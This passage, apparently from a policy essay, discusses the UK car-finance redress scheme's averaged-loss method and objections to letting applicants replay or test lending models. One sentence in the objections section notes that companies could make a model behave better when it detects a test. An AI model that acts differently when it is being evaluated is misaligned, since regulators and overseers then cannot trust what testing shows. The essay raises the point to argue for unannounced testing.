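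The British car-finance scheme pays people according to an average loss. It covers 12.1 million agreements, and the FCA expects firms to pay £7.5 billion if three quarters of eligible customers take part. Many customers had loans that let the broker raise the interest rate to earn more commission. A customer can't easily show what rate she would otherwise have paid, so the FCA compared these loans with others on which the broker earned a flat fee. For agreements from April 2014, it estimated that the average loss was equivalent to the difference between the rate charged and a rate 17 percent lower, such as 8.3 percent instead of 10 percent.

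Most customers will get the average of that estimated loss and the commission, plus interest. If the estimated loss is £600 and the commission was £900, the starting figure is £750. In limited circumstances, a lender can avoid paying by proving that the customer lost nothing, for example because no better deal was available. In about a third of cases, caps lower the payment so that customers don't end up better off than if firms had treated them fairly.

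Both sides have challenged the scheme. Mercedes-Benz Financial Services criticizes its "one-size-fits-all approach", according to FStech's *Lenders accuse FCA of working backwards on £9.1bn redress scheme*. Consumer Voice, which represents customers, objects that averaging the loss and the commission gives an "arbitrary" midpoint. A tribunal has suspended parts of the scheme, according to the FCA's *Motor finance scheme partially suspended*. *Tribunal extends motor finance challenge hearing to 3 March with redress suspended* (Wraight, 2026) reports that lenders don't have to pay until a hearing ends on 3 March 2027.

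In November the FCA also found that it had misclassified some of the loans behind the 17 percent figure. Business Quarter's *FCA identifies motor finance calculation errors* (2026) puts the effect at less than one percentage point, or under £10 per payment on average. That is small for each customer, but an error in a shared average affects every payment based on it. A scheme like this should therefore let outsiders check the data before it pays anyone.

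### Objections

People who receive too many notices stop reading them. If a bank updated its card model every month and told every customer each time, each customer would get twelve notices a year, most of them irrelevant. This is a good argument against notifying everyone of every update, but a much weaker one against including a version number and a right to replay in refusal letters, which applicants have reason to read anyway.

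A right to test a model can help people game it. Stewart replies that 50 queries can explore less than 1 percent of a typical model's possible inputs, and that Americans have tested landlords for discrimination since 1968 without the predicted abuse. For fraud detection, where the incentive to cheat is greatest, licensed representatives would run the tests. These limits should stop people from copying a model, but finding a single cutoff is much easier. If approval depends on income, seven well-chosen queries can locate the cutoff to within $1,000 anywhere between $0 and $128,000, so the lender still has to verify the incomes that people report. Replay on request reveals much less, because it gives only one more answer about a real application. Companies can also cheat by making a model behave better when it detects a test, so Stewart wants regulators to run unannounced tests too.

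Replay puts privacy at risk because the lender must keep credit reports and other sensitive files that it might otherwise delete. The lender can avoid much of this risk by running both models on the day of each decision and storing only the two answers, but then nobody can later correct an input or compare the decision with a different version of the model. Huang and Grote warn that the answers to test queries might also reveal sensitive information. Limiting the number of queries reduces that risk, but also the chance of finding useful evidence.

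Keeping old models working costs money. Stewart estimates that testing systems costs a single-digit percentage of what deployment costs, based partly on credit disputes that cost $5 to $10 each to handle. Those are mostly paperwork costs, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of keeping large models. A credit model is small enough to keep for years. An operator that rents a large language model may lose access when the supplier withdraws it, so it would have to store the old answers in advance or rely on reconsideration. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that if a company can't support meaningful challenges to a decision, it is questionable whether it should automate that decision at all.

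The most fundamental objection is that an applicant refused by a better model has not been wronged. The invented lender's new model chooses safer borrowers, and an applicant has no obvious right to benefit from the old model's mistakes. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that disagreement between models is not grounds for reversal if the lender has good reason to think its chosen model is better.

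But 80 percent of the 400 adverse flips, or 320 people, would have repaid. If the lender aims to lend to people who will repay, it made a mistake about each of them, even though its new model is better on average. The objection is therefore a reason against a right to the old model's answer, and against compensation when the change was lawful and careful, but not against reconsideration. An applicant whose data was wrong or whose evidence was overlooked is asking for a correct decision about herself, not for a worse model.
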